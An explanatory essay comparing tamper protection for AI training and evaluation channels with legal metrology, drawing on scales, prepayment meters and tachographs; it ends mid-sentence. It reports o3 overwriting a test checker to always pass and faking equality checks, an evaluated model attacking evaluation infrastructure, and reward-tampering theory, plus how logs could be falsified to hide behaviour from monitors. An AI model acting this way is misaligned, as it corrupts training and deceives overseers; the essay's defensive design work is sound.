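# Tamper resistance for the channels that train and evaluate AI

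## What the channels are and who might tamper with them

AI developers use measurements to train and evaluate their models. Software scores what a model did, logs record it, and people and monitoring programs watch for behaviour they should stop. Tamper resistance for these channels means keeping their readings accurate when a person, or the model itself, would gain from a false one. Electricity companies and weights-and-measures authorities have long dealt with a similar problem.

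METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3 tampered with a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had given o3 a task built on programming-contest problems. The model wrote a script to replace the solution-checking function with one that always reported success. Its answer to each problem was a minimal program that solved nothing, but the printed accuracy was always 1.0. A householder with an electricity meter on their own wall is in much the same position. A lower reading means a lower bill, and they can get at the meter at any hour with nobody watching. The checking function and the meter may both be accurate, but they are at risk because a party affected by the result can reach them.

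### Reward, logging and oversight

In reinforcement learning, a learning system (the AI model in training, including the agent built on it) attempts a task, a scorer turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. One complete attempt is an episode. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, describes a coding agent that issues a command inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), sees the output, and repeats this until it submits its work, when tests decide the reward. In a teaching example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a function runs the tests on the candidate code with a three-second limit and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. This reward doesn't record how the agent got the tests to pass. As *SERA* (2026) notes, the model in training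 also generates the attempts from which it learns, so training on an attempt that received a false 1 shapes the next version of the model. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls it almost tautological that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat.

The **reward channel** is everything between what the learning system did and the score that trains it. In the training set-up of *LEGO-RL* (2026), it runs from the sandbox through a verifier (the program that checks the work) into a data buffer, and from there to the trainer, which sends updated weights back to the servers that run the model. An evaluation has a similar scoring path, but people use the score to judge the system rather than train it. o3 earned no reward from METR's scores, and METR takes the cheating as evidence of what the model had learned earlier, in training environments that rewarded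 cheating.

The **logging channel** captures, carries and stores the record of what the system did. For a coding agent, this record includes the commands, file inspections, test runs, version-control operations, network accesses and edits that produced the final patch (Qwen Team, *The Verification Horizon*, 2026). Tests check only the final state of the code, so without the log, a fix the agent worked out itself can look identical to one it copied from the internet.

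The **oversight channel** consists of the monitors, alarms, reviewers and stop controls that people use to notice and halt bad behaviour. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a language model read each full sequence of reasoning and actions and label any cheating. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) passes each transcript to three model reviewers and combines their scores (CAISI, 2025). All of these reviewers rely on the log, so anyone who can falsify it can hide bad behaviour from them without tampering with the reviewers themselves.

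### The five parts of a measuring channel

The international vocabulary of metrology, in JCGM's entry *measuring chain*, defines a measuring chain as the series of elements that form a single path for the signal from a sensor to an output. The last element may be a device that indicates, records or stores the result, according to Electropedia's *measuring chain* (2001). An analysis of tampering must also include the step where a person or program acts on the reading, because the reading harms or helps nobody before then. With that step included, any measuring channel has five parts.

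| Part | Electricity meter | Coding task scored by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or input | The measuring element, which turns current and voltage into a signal | The files the agent leaves, and how they behave when the tests run |
| Transmission | The path inside the meter, and the link or meter reader that takes readings to the company | The path from sandbox to scorer, and from scorer to trainer |
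| Computation | Adding up power over time and applying any multiplier | The tests, and the script that turns their results into 1 or 0 |
| Record | The register that stores the total, and the company's copy | The stored reward and the log of the episode |
| Decision | The bill | The update to the model or, in an evaluation, a judgement about it |

The meter's column takes its terms from the Australian National Measurement Institute's *NMI R 46-1-2 Active-energy electricity meters* (2022). The meter computes an integral, $E = \int_0^T u(t)\,i(t)\,dt$, where $u$ is the voltage, $i$ the current and $E$ the energy that has passed by time $T$. The order of the parts is only approximate, because a signal travels inside the meter before the computation and a reading travels to the company after it. Someone could interfere with either transmission separately.

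*FrogNano* (2026) describes the steps for the coding column in detail. The agent sees only a written description of a bug. When it finishes, the harness (the software around a model that runs it, gives it tools, and records and selects results) overwrites some test files with hidden tests, discarding any changes the agent made to those files. It then runs the tests that the bug had caused to fail, along with tests that passed before and must still pass. The reward is 1 only if all of them pass. The agent's edits to the overwritten files cannot change the score, whatever the agent intended, but its edits to other test files survive and can change it.

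Nobody can protect the input from the agent in the same way, because the agent's task is to change those files. *Truthgate* (2026) makes this point about SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. SWE-bench runs its tests on the repository as the agent leaves it, so a cheating agent controls what the tests run on.

### Error, reward hacking and tampering

Many wrong readings come from honest error rather than tampering, meaning that nobody caused them in order to gain from them. The National Measurement Institute defines a meter's error as the indicated value minus the reference value, divided by the reference value, so a meter that shows 102 kilowatt-hours when 100 have passed has an error of +2%. The maximum permissible error is the most extreme value that the rules allow. Test suites also err, by passing wrong solutions (false positives) or failing right ones (false negatives). *The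 Verification Horizon* reports tests that required a typing mistake as the correct output, and instructions that referred the agent to private Slack discussions it could not open. Such faulty tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks that a model never solved, so part of the apparent difficulty was bad measurement.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way that the designer did not intend, and it too can happen without tampering with the instrument. Rogero recalls a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups and never finished the course. Its score was correct under the game's rules. A coding agent that copies a future repair from the project's history also gets a correct reading, since the code now works and the tests pass. The equivalent for electricity would be a scheme that aims to reduce pollution by giving customers a rebate for using less electricity, and a customer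 who earns the rebate by burning coal instead. Usage varies, and *FrogNano* and METR both apply the term to every kind of cheating, including attacks on the scorer.

*Tampering* is narrower. It means changing the channel so that its reading no longer reflects what happened. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds and exclude the mere gaming of a badly chosen rule from both. Their notation makes the difference easy to see. In the simplest case, where the score depends only on the latest observation, the reward that the agent receives at time $t$ is

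$$R_t = R\big(O(S_t;\,\Theta^O_t);\,\Theta^R_t\big)$$

Here $S_t$ is the real state of the world, $O$ gives what the scorer observes of it, and $R$ turns the observation into a number. The two $\Theta$ terms are the settings that determine how observing and scoring work.

- *Tampering with the scoring function* changes $\Theta^R$. Everitt and colleagues include in it any improper influence on the feedback that trains or corrects the function.
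- *Tampering with the scorer's inputs* changes $\Theta^O$, so that an intact function works from false information. One of their hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

An agent that games the rule changes only $S_t$. It reaches a state of the world that the scorer sees accurately and overrates.

They illustrate both kinds in a small grid world where the agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the scoring function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. The agent can correct it by visiting a square that represents the user, but two other squares let it switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The agent that collects the most reward sets both to +1 and gathers everything. In another version, the scoring rule is fixed and counts the diamonds in view,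 but certain squares add fake diamonds to the agent's view. The best-scoring agent covers its whole view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal. Altering the multiplier on a meter's register would be tampering of the first kind, and running a wire around the measuring element would be the second.

The boundary between a scorer's input and its computation is less clear in software than in a grid world. In another of METR's cases, o3 had to produce a numerical result for comparison with a correct one. It returned an object with its own definition of equality, so the comparison came out true whatever the right answer was. The object was an input, but it changed the computation. This may not be a serious problem for Everitt and colleagues' definitions, which already rest on the designer's assumptions, such as that the agent leaves the scorer's source code alone. They need such assumptions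 because a list of states and actions doesn't identify which part of the world is the scorer.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) says a reward that captures the aim poorly needs a better specification, whereas manipulation of the measurement needs an architecture in which agents do not control their reward signals. The boat's problem was a poorly specified reward, so securing the scorer would not have fixed it.

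### Whose intention counts

Evaluators need a definition of cheating that they can apply to a transcript, which is awkward if the definition depends on whether the model knowingly broke a rule. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (CAISI, 2025) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". It sorts cases into *solution contamination*, where the model finds the answer in a place it shouldn't have had access to, and *grader gaming*, where it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. Grader gaming includes some tampering, such as disabling the checks inside a test, and some hacking that involves no tampering, as when models on certain security tasks crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the particular vulnerability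 the task specified.

NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, explains why this depends on the evaluator's intention rather than the model's. An evaluation is useful if its result holds outside the test. When a model passes by using a loophole, the result no longer does, even if the model couldn't have known the loophole was off limits. Loopholes also distort comparisons between models, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that doesn't.

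AISI instead applies the label to actions that are outside the task's scope or that its rules forbid, though it too does so without implying deceptive intent. The two definitions can conflict. METR saw agents write code to read an answer file that did not exist, and after some hesitation counted this as reward hacking. Under CAISI's definition it would not be cheating, because the attempt solved nothing and spoiled no measurement. The model's own understanding still matters for judging what training has produced. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. That is bad news about the model, but the score would have been just as worthless if o3 had answered "yes".

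### Resistant, evident and responding

Protection against tampering takes several forms. A *tamper-resistant* object is hard to alter, like a safe bolted to the floor. A *tamper-evident* object can be altered, but not without leaving a detectable trace, like the broken foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. A *tamper-responding* object acts when attacked, like a shop's security tag that bursts and stains the coat. *Physical Security Attacks and Defenses for Computing Systems* (Weingart, 1999) gives engineering examples, including chip coatings for resistance, paint that "bleeds" for evidence, and the erasure of secret data for response. It lists detection as a fourth item, since a device can respond only to what its membranes and sensors pick up.

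In a training run, tamper evidence and tamper resistance differ mainly in timing. A tamper-evident log preserves proof that somebody altered an episode's record, but if nobody checks the log before the trainer uses the reward, the false reading has already changed the model. Tamper resistance works earlier, by making the record harder to alter, but it may not last. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they look for designs in which the agent has nothing to gain by tampering.

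### Who gains from a false reading

An interested party is anyone who gains if the reading is wrong. The learning system is one in a limited sense that doesn't require wishes or awareness. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can cause it and doing so raises the reward it receives. They leave open how much understanding an agent would need to act on such a goal. Trial and error might be enough, because a system that produces a false 1 by accident gets the same reinforcement as one that planned it.

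False rewards during training hurt the developer by producing a worse model, but a flattering score in a published evaluation can help sell the model.

Computer security usually deals with outsiders, such as an intruder who wants some behaviour to go unrecorded or a rival who wants a competitor's model to look bad. CAISI has begun to ask about risks from models that no attacker has touched as well. Its request for public comment on the security of AI agents, as MeriTalk reported in January 2026, covers "uncompromised models" that may still pursue misaligned objectives.

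It can be hard to tell the parties apart during an incident. One of AISI's security evaluations was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model under test kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an external internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Because it came from the open internet, a defender would expect it to be the work of an outsider.

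## How the law protects a meter from approval to inspection

A shopkeeper who sells cheese by weight earns more if the scale reads heavy. The shopkeeper has to use the scale, so nobody can keep it out of their reach. Instead, officials check the design before it goes on sale, test individual scales, require seals on the settings that affect the reading, and return later to see whether anyone has changed those settings.

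Much of the technical detail is in OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023). OIML is the intergovernmental organisation for legal metrology (measurement that the law controls), and countries can write its guidance into national law. The main US rules are in Handbook 44, *Specifications, Tolerances, and Other Technical Requirements for Weighing and Measuring Devices*, which many states and local authorities adopt. Chavez Baucom, Benham and colleagues (2025) prepared the 2026 edition.

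### Approving the design

In *type approval*, an authority examines one or more specimens of a new model and issues a certificate for the design. OIML requires the manufacturer to document every command and its effects, and prohibits hidden functions. In the US, the certificate is called a Certificate of Conformance, and its number goes on each device. The National Council on Weights and Measures (NCWM), which also adopts the amendments to Handbook 44, publishes the checklist and test procedures for scales in *Publication 14 Weighing Devices 2026* (2026).

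Most of what could go wrong in a modern scale is in its software, and OIML has rules for the parts of that software that are *legally relevant*, meaning subject to legal control. These include the parts critical to making the measurement, protecting it or completing the sale.

The *software identification* rule requires that a scale be able to show which software it is running, and that any modified version get a new identifier. At normal risk, a version number is enough. At raised risk, the scale displays a checksum, a short value it computes from the whole program. Someone who edits the program then can't keep the old identifier unless they also tamper with the routine that computes it. A developer could store a similar checksum of the scorer with every reward to identify which rewards came from a modified version.

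A shop scale may also play advertisements or exchange data with an inventory system. Under *software separation*, the manufacturer puts the legally relevant functions in their own modules, which connect to the rest of the software through a defined interface. The manufacturer can then update the advertisements without having the scale verified again. A harness likewise does many jobs besides scoring, and engineers change it often. Separating out the scorer would leave them much less code to examine and protect.

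Everything that enters the legally relevant part must pass through a *protective interface*, a module that accepts only documented commands and discards the rest. OIML gives the example of an electricity meter that accepts a command to adjust its calibration factor only when a switch inside its sealed housing is in a certain position, and otherwise discards the command. An interface of this kind would have accepted only a plain number in the case where o3 returned an object with its own definition of equality.

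How strict the rules are depends on the risk. OIML suggests considering factors such as the value of the goods, how motivated someone might be to commit fraud, whether the device is left unattended, and whether anyone can repeat or check the measurement later.

### Listing assets and attacks

Rules written for particular technologies go out of date, and a manufacturer can satisfy every one of them and still leave a gap. WELMEC, a cooperation of European legal metrology authorities, rewrote its advisory software guides in 2026 with this sort of problem in mind. WELMEC's *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026) derives the requirements in five steps:

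1. Identify the assets, meaning the things that need protection.
2. Decide which properties of each asset to protect. The choices are integrity (nobody has improperly changed it), authenticity (it comes from the right source) and availability (it is there when needed).
3. Find every instance of each asset, including copies in transit.
4. Identify the risks to those properties.
5. Write requirements that minimise the risks.

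The six kinds of asset apply fairly easily to the coding task from the previous section, although WELMEC's guides cover only measuring instruments.

| Asset | Shop scale | Coding task scored by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The program that turns the sensor's signal into a weight | The tests, and the script that turns their results into 1 or 0 |
| Parameters | Calibration factor, number of readings to average | Time limit, list of tests that must pass |
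| Measurement data | The sensor's signal | The output of each test |
| Measurement result | The weight, and the price if the scale computes it | The reward |
| Evidence of an intervention | Event counter or change log | Record of changes to the scorer and its settings |
| Inscriptions | Required markings on the scale | Version label attached to the reward |

The third step is easy to neglect. In the training set-up described earlier, a reward passes from the verifier to a data buffer and then to the trainer. Protecting the verifier does not protect the reward in the buffer or at the trainer.

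Protections can also become assets. If a checksum guards the weighing function, someone could attack the routine that calculates the checksum or the stored value it has to match, so WELMEC counts both as assets. This chain of protections has to end somewhere, and in one of OIML's examples it ends at the audit-trail module, which updates do not change.

An examiner identifies the risks by comparing the assets with a list of known attack vectors, the technical steps an attacker could take to carry out a threat. WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2026) lists thirteen generic vectors, including interference through the boot process, the user interface or unrelated software on the same device; the replacement of components; the interception of data between components; and the use of one identifier for two versions of a program. For each asset, the examiner checks that an improper change is either impossible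 or sure to be detected and acted on.

The manufacturer can use a solution that WELMEC has already assessed, or justify its own with a risk assessment that combines the likelihood of an attack with its consequences. Whether a solution is adequate depends on the technology. For example, a hardware seal cannot protect a wireless link to cloud storage, because an attacker can manipulate the link without touching the hardware. WELMEC puts instruments into risk classes from B to E. From class D upwards, the assessment must include a search for attacks beyond the generic list, and in class E the examiner also reads the source code. Examiners who have trouble with the new method can keep using the 2025 guide for 18 months after publication.

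WELMEC also specifies that an instrument whose protection relies on detecting changes must check itself periodically. If it finds an inadmissible change to its software or parameters, it must deactivate its indications and make clear that its results are invalid. For a training run, the equivalent would be to discard every reward from a scorer that failed its check, before the trainer uses any of them.

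### Verification and the chain of standards

A scale built to an approved design can still be inaccurate, so the law also provides for *verification* of the individual instrument, which ends in a mark or a certificate. Similarly, a careful review of a scorer's code doesn't establish that a particular training run used that code.

An official tests a scale by putting known weights on it and comparing the reading with their true value. NIST's *General Code* (2026), the part of Handbook 44 that applies to every kind of device, has two sets of limits on the error. The tighter *acceptance tolerances* apply to equipment that is new or has just returned to use after an overhaul or an official rejection. The looser *maintenance tolerances* apply to equipment in ordinary use, to allow for some wear.

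The test is only as accurate as the official's weights. A laboratory calibrates these by comparing them with its own better reference weights, which a more accurate laboratory has compared with its standards, and so on up to the national standard. Every comparison adds some uncertainty, so each standard should be considerably more accurate than whatever it tests.

Sometimes an official has to use a less accurate reference. For one class of these, Type 2 transfer standards, NIST adjusts the tolerance:

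$$\text{tolerance applied} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{mpe} + U, \qquad U \le \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{mpe}$$

Here mpe is the ordinary maximum permissible error and $U$ is the uncertainty of the reference. Suppose a device has an ordinary tolerance of 6 units and the reference is uncertain by 3. The official applies a tolerance of 4 + 3 = 7, which gives the owner the benefit of the doubt. For this device, the rule permits an uncertainty of at most 4, so the tolerance can't exceed 8, a third more than usual.

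Developers could calibrate a scorer by giving it submissions whose correct scores they already know, but the chain of reference standards above it would be short. For a coding task, the best reference may be the judgement of a few experienced programmers, and no national laboratory keeps a more accurate standard to check that judgement against.

### What to seal

A scale has dozens of settings, and sealing all of them would make it unusable. NIST's *Audit Trail Criteria* (2003), a set of training slides, defines *sealable parameters* as settings that affect the measurement and have a significant potential for fraud, as well as settings that can be adjusted beyond what the rules allow. The need for a seal depends on how easy the fraud would be and how likely it is to go unnoticed.

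The span, which determines how much the reading rises for each added kilogram, is sealable. A shopkeeper who raised it by 2% would overcharge every customer by 2%, and few would notice. The number of readings that the scale averages is also sealable. The price per kilogram is not sealable, because the shopkeeper changes it routinely. A setting also doesn't need a seal if a wrong choice would produce an obvious error.

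The same test would be useful for a training set-up. A scorer's time limit should probably be sealed, because nobody can see its effect in an individual reward. A setting probably doesn't need a seal if a wrong value makes every episode crash.

US rules on sealing have changed with the technology. Before 1979, they accepted only lead-and-wire seals, and only on adjustments that affected performance. Pressure-sensitive seals became acceptable in 1979. In 1985, a new paragraph, G-S.8, extended sealing to all electronic adjustable components. A 1989 amendment recognised electronic audit trails as an alternative to physical seals.

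NIST gives several reasons for accepting audit trails. A broken wire shows that someone had access to an adjustment, but not whether they changed anything. An audit trail shows whether and how often settings were changed, and the more detailed kind also records the new values. An honest owner can use it to catch an employee who tampers. And if a computer in the back office can recalibrate the scale, a wire around the scale's housing doesn't prevent that.

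For this reason the required protection rises with the ease of remote adjustment. The slides set out three categories for scales:

| Category | How someone can adjust the scale | Required protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only at the scale | A physical seal, or two event counters |
| 2 | Remotely, if hardware at the scale enables access | A physical seal on that hardware, or two event counters |
| 3 | Remotely, with no restriction or only a software control such as a password | An event logger |

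An event counter is a number that rises when someone changes a sealable parameter. There are two counters, one for calibration (adjustments for accuracy) and one for configuration (settings that normally stay as they were at installation). An event logger records a counter from 000 to 999, the identity of the parameter, the date and time, and the new value. OIML requires an audit trail to include the old value as well.

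A scale protected only by a password falls into the category with the strictest requirement. Most scorers and logs in AI development would too, since engineers adjust them over a network and software controls access.

According to Measurement Canada's *Principles for Event Loggers*, the purpose of a logger is to secure sensitive adjustments while still allowing changes. This is probably the most useful idea in these rules for AI developers, who have to correct faulty tests and adjust scoring during a project. They can still require every change to leave a record that the person or program making the change cannot remove.

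### Repairs and updates

Scales drift, so repairers must be able to adjust them. In one of OIML's examples, the repairer can reach the sealable settings only by breaking a mechanical seal and using the switch under it. In another, for raised risk, the repairer inserts a smart card with a personal identification number, and the audit trail records whose card it was and every change made. National law may require a new verification after a repair. NIST requires adjustments to bring the error as close to zero as practicable, so a repairer may not set a scale to read as heavy as the tolerance permits.

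Software updates raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a manufacturer may want to change thousands of instruments overnight. OIML has two procedures for these updates.

A *verified update* works like a repair. Someone has to break a physical or electronic seal for the update to take effect, and a person should be on site to check the installation. The instrument should then stay out of legal use until an official has verified it again and the seals are back in place.

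A *traced update* needs no new verification, but it must leave existing parameters alone. Once somebody starts it, the procedure runs automatically:

1. The instrument loads the new software without activating it.
2. It checks that nobody has altered the software, for example by comparing a checksum.
3. It checks that the software comes from the owner of the certificate, for example through a digital signature.
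4. If both checks succeed, it installs the software, logs the update and activates the new version.

If either check fails, the instrument keeps the old version or stops measuring. The audit trail records every update attempt, successful or not, with the time, the old and new versions, and the source if known. The update may not erase or overwrite the trail. OIML recommends only the verified procedure for calibration parameters. A signature can establish who sent a new calibration factor, but someone still has to put weights on the scale to check whether the factor is right.

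US law has a similar but shorter rule. Since 2016, the NIST code has treated any update to metrologically significant software as a sealable event.

OIML also covers instruments whose software learns, and gives the example of a neural network with a fixed structure whose weights change from time to time. The instrument computes a hash (a fixed-length digest) of all the weights, logs it at every change, and keeps the matching file of weights for as long as national law requires. Logging the source of such changes can let the instrument adapt without a new verification each time.

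A reward model is in a similar situation. It is a neural network that scores another model's work, and developers may retrain it during a project. The hash would identify which weights produced a disputed reward, and the stored file would let someone run them again, but neither would show that the new weights score accurately. OIML recognises this difficulty and notes that its drafting groups may have to reconsider how far a test at a few points predicts such an instrument's performance across its whole range.

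### What an inspector checks

After a scale has been in use for some time, an inspector tests it and checks its seals. *Inspecting Equipment with Audit Trails* (Williams, 2003) describes the procedure for an electronic seal. The inspector checks the certificate for how to open the audit trail, records its contents, leaves the viewing mode, and compares the values with earlier ones. In deciding what to do next, the inspector also considers the test results, complaints and the history of the business.

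Suppose the calibration counter stood at 014 and the configuration counter at 006 at the last visit, and today they stand at 017 and 006. Nobody has changed the configuration, but someone has entered the calibration mode and made changes in three separate sessions. The counter rises only once per session, however many settings a person alters. The shopkeeper has invoices for two repairs, which leaves one session unexplained. The inspector can't tell from the counters what was changed in that session, but has good reason to ask.

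The test weights might not have revealed anything, because a shopkeeper could raise the span on Saturday morning and restore it that night, and the scale would pass on Monday. The counter would still be two higher than before, but that is evidence only if somebody recorded the earlier value and kept it where the shopkeeper could not alter it. An AI developer who tests a scorer before and after a training run would likewise miss any change made and reversed in between.

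A Category 3 scale would have a full log for the inspector to read. The log must have room for ten records per sealable parameter, up to a maximum requirement of 1,000. For $p$ parameters, the required capacity is

$$N = \min(10p,\ 1000)$$

A device with 30 sealable parameters therefore needs room for 300 records, while a device with 100 or 150 needs room for 1,000. NCWM's *Review of Block 3 Items Category 3 Method of Sealing Paragraphs* (2026) shows the same figures in the current rules for fuel pumps, water meters and electric-vehicle chargers, among others. The 2026 NIST code also applies them to event loggers in devices adjusted through a removable memory card.

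All parameters share the 300 records, so frequent changes to one can use up most of them. In the NIST slides, once the log is full, each new event deletes the oldest one. Someone could therefore erase an incriminating record by making 300 more changes, though the inspector would then ask why the log was full of recent entries. OIML also permits blocking further changes unless someone breaks the seal. For traced updates, it requires enough space to cover the period between at least two successive verifications or inspections. The choice between deleting old records and blocking changes matters more for a log of an AI agent's actions, because the agent can produce any number of entries.

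The inspector also needs access to the log. Fuel pumps may supply it on paper or electronically, and NCWM's *2026 NTEP Weighing Sector Agenda* (2026) describes a proposal to extend the wording adopted for fuel pumps in 2022 to other measuring devices. Under the current wording for electric-vehicle chargers, the log "may be provided electronically" at the time of inspection. In its comments in the NCWM review, NIST's Office of Weights and Measures worries that people could read this as making the log itself optional, and asks how an inspector would then verify the seal.

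An official can reject a scale that fails. After repair, the scale must meet the tighter acceptance tolerances if its first official test comes within 30 days. Handbook 44 sets the technical requirements, while penalties come from the laws of the states that adopt it and may depend on whether the owner acted deliberately.

Individual tests can miss a shop that keeps every scale slightly wrong in its own favour. The NIST code therefore has a rule for the equipment in one place of business as a group. If the errors are predominantly in the shop's favour, the equipment doesn't count as properly maintained. A shop with ten scales, nine of them reading a little heavy, could break this rule even though each scale is within its tolerance. Developers could similarly count how many of a scorer's known mistakes raise the model's reward. If nearly all of them do, the model may have learned the scorer's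 weak points during training, although a test suite that was too lenient from the start would produce the same pattern.

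## How meters have been cheated in practice

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, studied how people cheated prepayment electricity meters and tachographs, the devices that record a truck's speed and its driver's hours. He helped design prepayment meters for South Africa, and in 1998 the British government hired him to look for weaknesses in a planned digital tachograph. He describes both kinds of meter in *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020).

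### Prepayment electricity meters

A household with a prepayment meter pays for electricity before using it. In South Africa the customer usually buys a 20-digit number, called a token, from a shop, a cash machine or a website, and enters it into the meter. The token is an encrypted instruction to that meter, for example to supply 50 kilowatt-hours. The meter cuts off the power when the credit runs out. The country chose prepayment because many of the homes it was connecting had no address or credit rating. By December 2019, 68 million meters in 98 countries used STS, the specification that came out of this work.

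The designers had to stop people from forging tokens, from using a token in the wrong meter, and from using it twice in the right one. In the early systems, each neighbourhood had a vending machine that held a secret *vend key*. Encrypting a meter's number under the vend key gave the key for that meter:

$$K_{ID} = \{ID\}_{KV}$$

Here $ID$ is the meter's number, $KV$ is the vend key, $K_{ID}$ is the meter's own key, and the braces stand for encryption. The vending machine can recompute any local meter's key from its number, so it needs no list of keys. The meter needs only $K_{ID}$, so a thief who extracts it can make tokens only for that meter. To prevent reuse, every token also contains a serial number or a random number.

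Criminals stole vending machines, which held the vend key, and sold tokens in competition with the utility. Stopping them generally meant changing the key in every local meter. The designers then added a credit balance to the chip that protects the vend key. Each sale reduces the balance, and the operating company restores it only after the cash reaches the bank, so a stolen machine eventually runs out of credit and stops selling tokens. Operators later moved to sales points that get each token from a central server.

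Customers and vending staff found other ways to get free electricity:

- One make of meter went to maximum credit when the voltage fell from 220 to 180 volts. Young people in Soweto noticed, and began causing voltage drops on purpose, which credited all the meters in the neighbourhood. Nobody had specified a test for low voltage. The manufacturer had to withdraw and reprogram 100,000 meters, and almost went bankrupt.
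- Another make gave unlimited credit after damage to one part of its circuitry. People had started damaging meters because the utility credited customers whose meters lightning had destroyed with whatever they claimed to have left.
- A third stored only the serial number of the last token, so it would accept two old tokens indefinitely if the customer alternated them.
- Some meters gave refunds but still accepted a copy of the refunded token.
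- Others sold electricity by value rather than quantity, and vending staff discovered that they could set the price close to zero.

None of these failures involved breaking the cipher. A meter that adds free credit during a voltage drop may still decrypt every token correctly, because that credit doesn't come from a token. Anderson writes that people found the bugs by accident and exploited them opportunistically. He recommends prolonged field testing and using more than one expert, since even the best will miss things.

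Because any company can become a reseller, a crooked firm can commit fraud without exploiting a bug. It can buy meters and a vending station, install them in a housing estate and collect the tenants' money itself. Utilities still need audits and inspections to find such schemes.

Good figures on fraud against smart meters, which report readings by radio or over the power lines, are hard to find. Older figures for ordinary meters can be misleading. Enlit's *Meter tampering* reports that inspectors in Cyprus found tampering in 2,373 of 3,177 meters (75%) in 2008, but the auditor general estimated that only a third of all the country's meters had been tampered with. The inspectors had presumably gone to suspicious households first.

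### What 1,060 tachograph convictions show

Truck drivers who are paid to deliver quickly have a reason to want a tachograph to miss some of their driving, because EU rules normally limit them to nine hours a day. Until 2006, most European tachographs recorded speed and distance on a waxed paper chart, on which the driver wrote a name and starting point. Anderson calls it a design error that the same instrument usually controlled the truck's speed limiter, which gave drivers a second reason to tamper with it.

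*On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (Anderson, 1998) uses a UK Vehicle Inspectorate survey of 1,060 convictions, 854 of drivers and 206 of operators (the trucking companies).

| What the offender exploited | Drivers | Operators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 68% | 71% | about 69% |
| Power supply, sensor and cabling | 25% | 21% | about 24% |
| The instrument itself | 5% | 7% | about 5% |
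| Radio-controlled devices and similar | 5 convictions | 1 conviction | 0.6% |

The last column combines the other two. Anderson's textbook gives rounder shares of about 70%, 20%, 6% and under 1%.

The best-known procedural fraud is *ghosting*. A company that sends one truck each way between Dundee and Southampton every day needs four drivers, because the trip takes about ten hours and one person cannot legally drive it every day. Some companies used two. The drivers met halfway, at Penrith, swapped trucks, put in new charts and drove home. Each driver's charts then seemed to show every other night spent in Penrith. The instruments recorded the trucks' movements accurately, but the charts gave inspectors a false record of who had been driving.

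Fraud in the tachograph's power supply and cabling mostly meant cutting the power or interrupting the electrical pulses from the gearbox sensor. Some drivers bribed fitters to attach the seals badly. One manufacturer put the anti-lock brakes on the same fuse as the tachograph to deter drivers from cutting its power, but many did so anyway and disabled their own brakes. Fraud in the instrument itself was usually miscalibration, often by a corrupt fitter who set it to show about 90% of the true speed.

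Radio-controlled devices hidden in the tachograph cable lowered the recorded speed when the driver pressed a button. If police caught a truck speeding but couldn't find the device, they had trouble getting a conviction. The tachograph contradicted their radar, and its intact seal and apparently good calibration made the false reading more believable.

The survey has an important limit, which is that it counts only the people who were caught. If $f_i$ is how often people commit fraud of kind $i$, and $d_i$ is the chance that it ends in a conviction, the number of convictions is

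$$c_i = f_i\,d_i$$

Procedural convictions outnumbered those for radio-controlled devices by about 120 to 1. If a procedural fraud was 20 times as likely as a device fraud to end in a conviction, the real ratio of frauds would be only 6 to 1. Nobody knows the true value of $d_i$, but Anderson reports intelligence that the devices were becoming widespread and attributes the lack of convictions to how hard they were to find. Close examination found signs of past tampering in 20–40% of vehicles run by operators linked to persistent offenders.

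Officers usually discovered even technical tampering by procedural means. A truck can't get from Dundee to Southampton, about 800 kilometres, in a recorded 600.

### Why digital tachographs did not end the fraud

An earlier move from cable-driven to electronic tachographs had already made tampering worse. The oldest models took their input from a rotating cable, which was likely to break if someone jammed it. Electronic models received pulses along a wire instead, and convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold after the change.

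Digital tachographs became compulsory in new trucks in 2006. Each driver has a smartcard that holds 28 days of driving hours, and a unit in the vehicle holds a year's records. In 1998, Anderson predicted that this would do little to stop procedural fraud, since a company could run one truck with a digital tachograph and one with an old one, and split each driver's hours between them. He also expected drivers to destroy inconvenient cards, because the rules allowed them to drive for 15 days while they waited for a replacement. In 2007, he found that he had mostly been right. Drivers also borrowed cards from friends or obtained second cards in other countries.

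Inspectors also lost information when digital records replaced paper charts. A paper chart recorded speed almost second by second, and an experienced inspector could often sense that something was wrong with it. The digital record mainly showed whether the driver had broken the rules, so inspectors had fewer grounds for suspicion.

To address the devices hidden in the cable, the designers had the gearbox sensor encrypt its pulses so that any alteration on the way would be detected. According to the Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Digital tachographs*, the unit also records attempts to tamper with the cable or install equipment in it.

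Fraudsters then moved to the other side of the encryption. They took the genuine sensor off the gearbox and put it in a device that simulated a gearbox, where it measured whatever movement the driver chose. If $x$ is the truck's true movement and $x'$ the simulated one, the sensor sends $E_K(x')$, the encryption of $x'$ under the shared key $K$, and the vehicle unit computes

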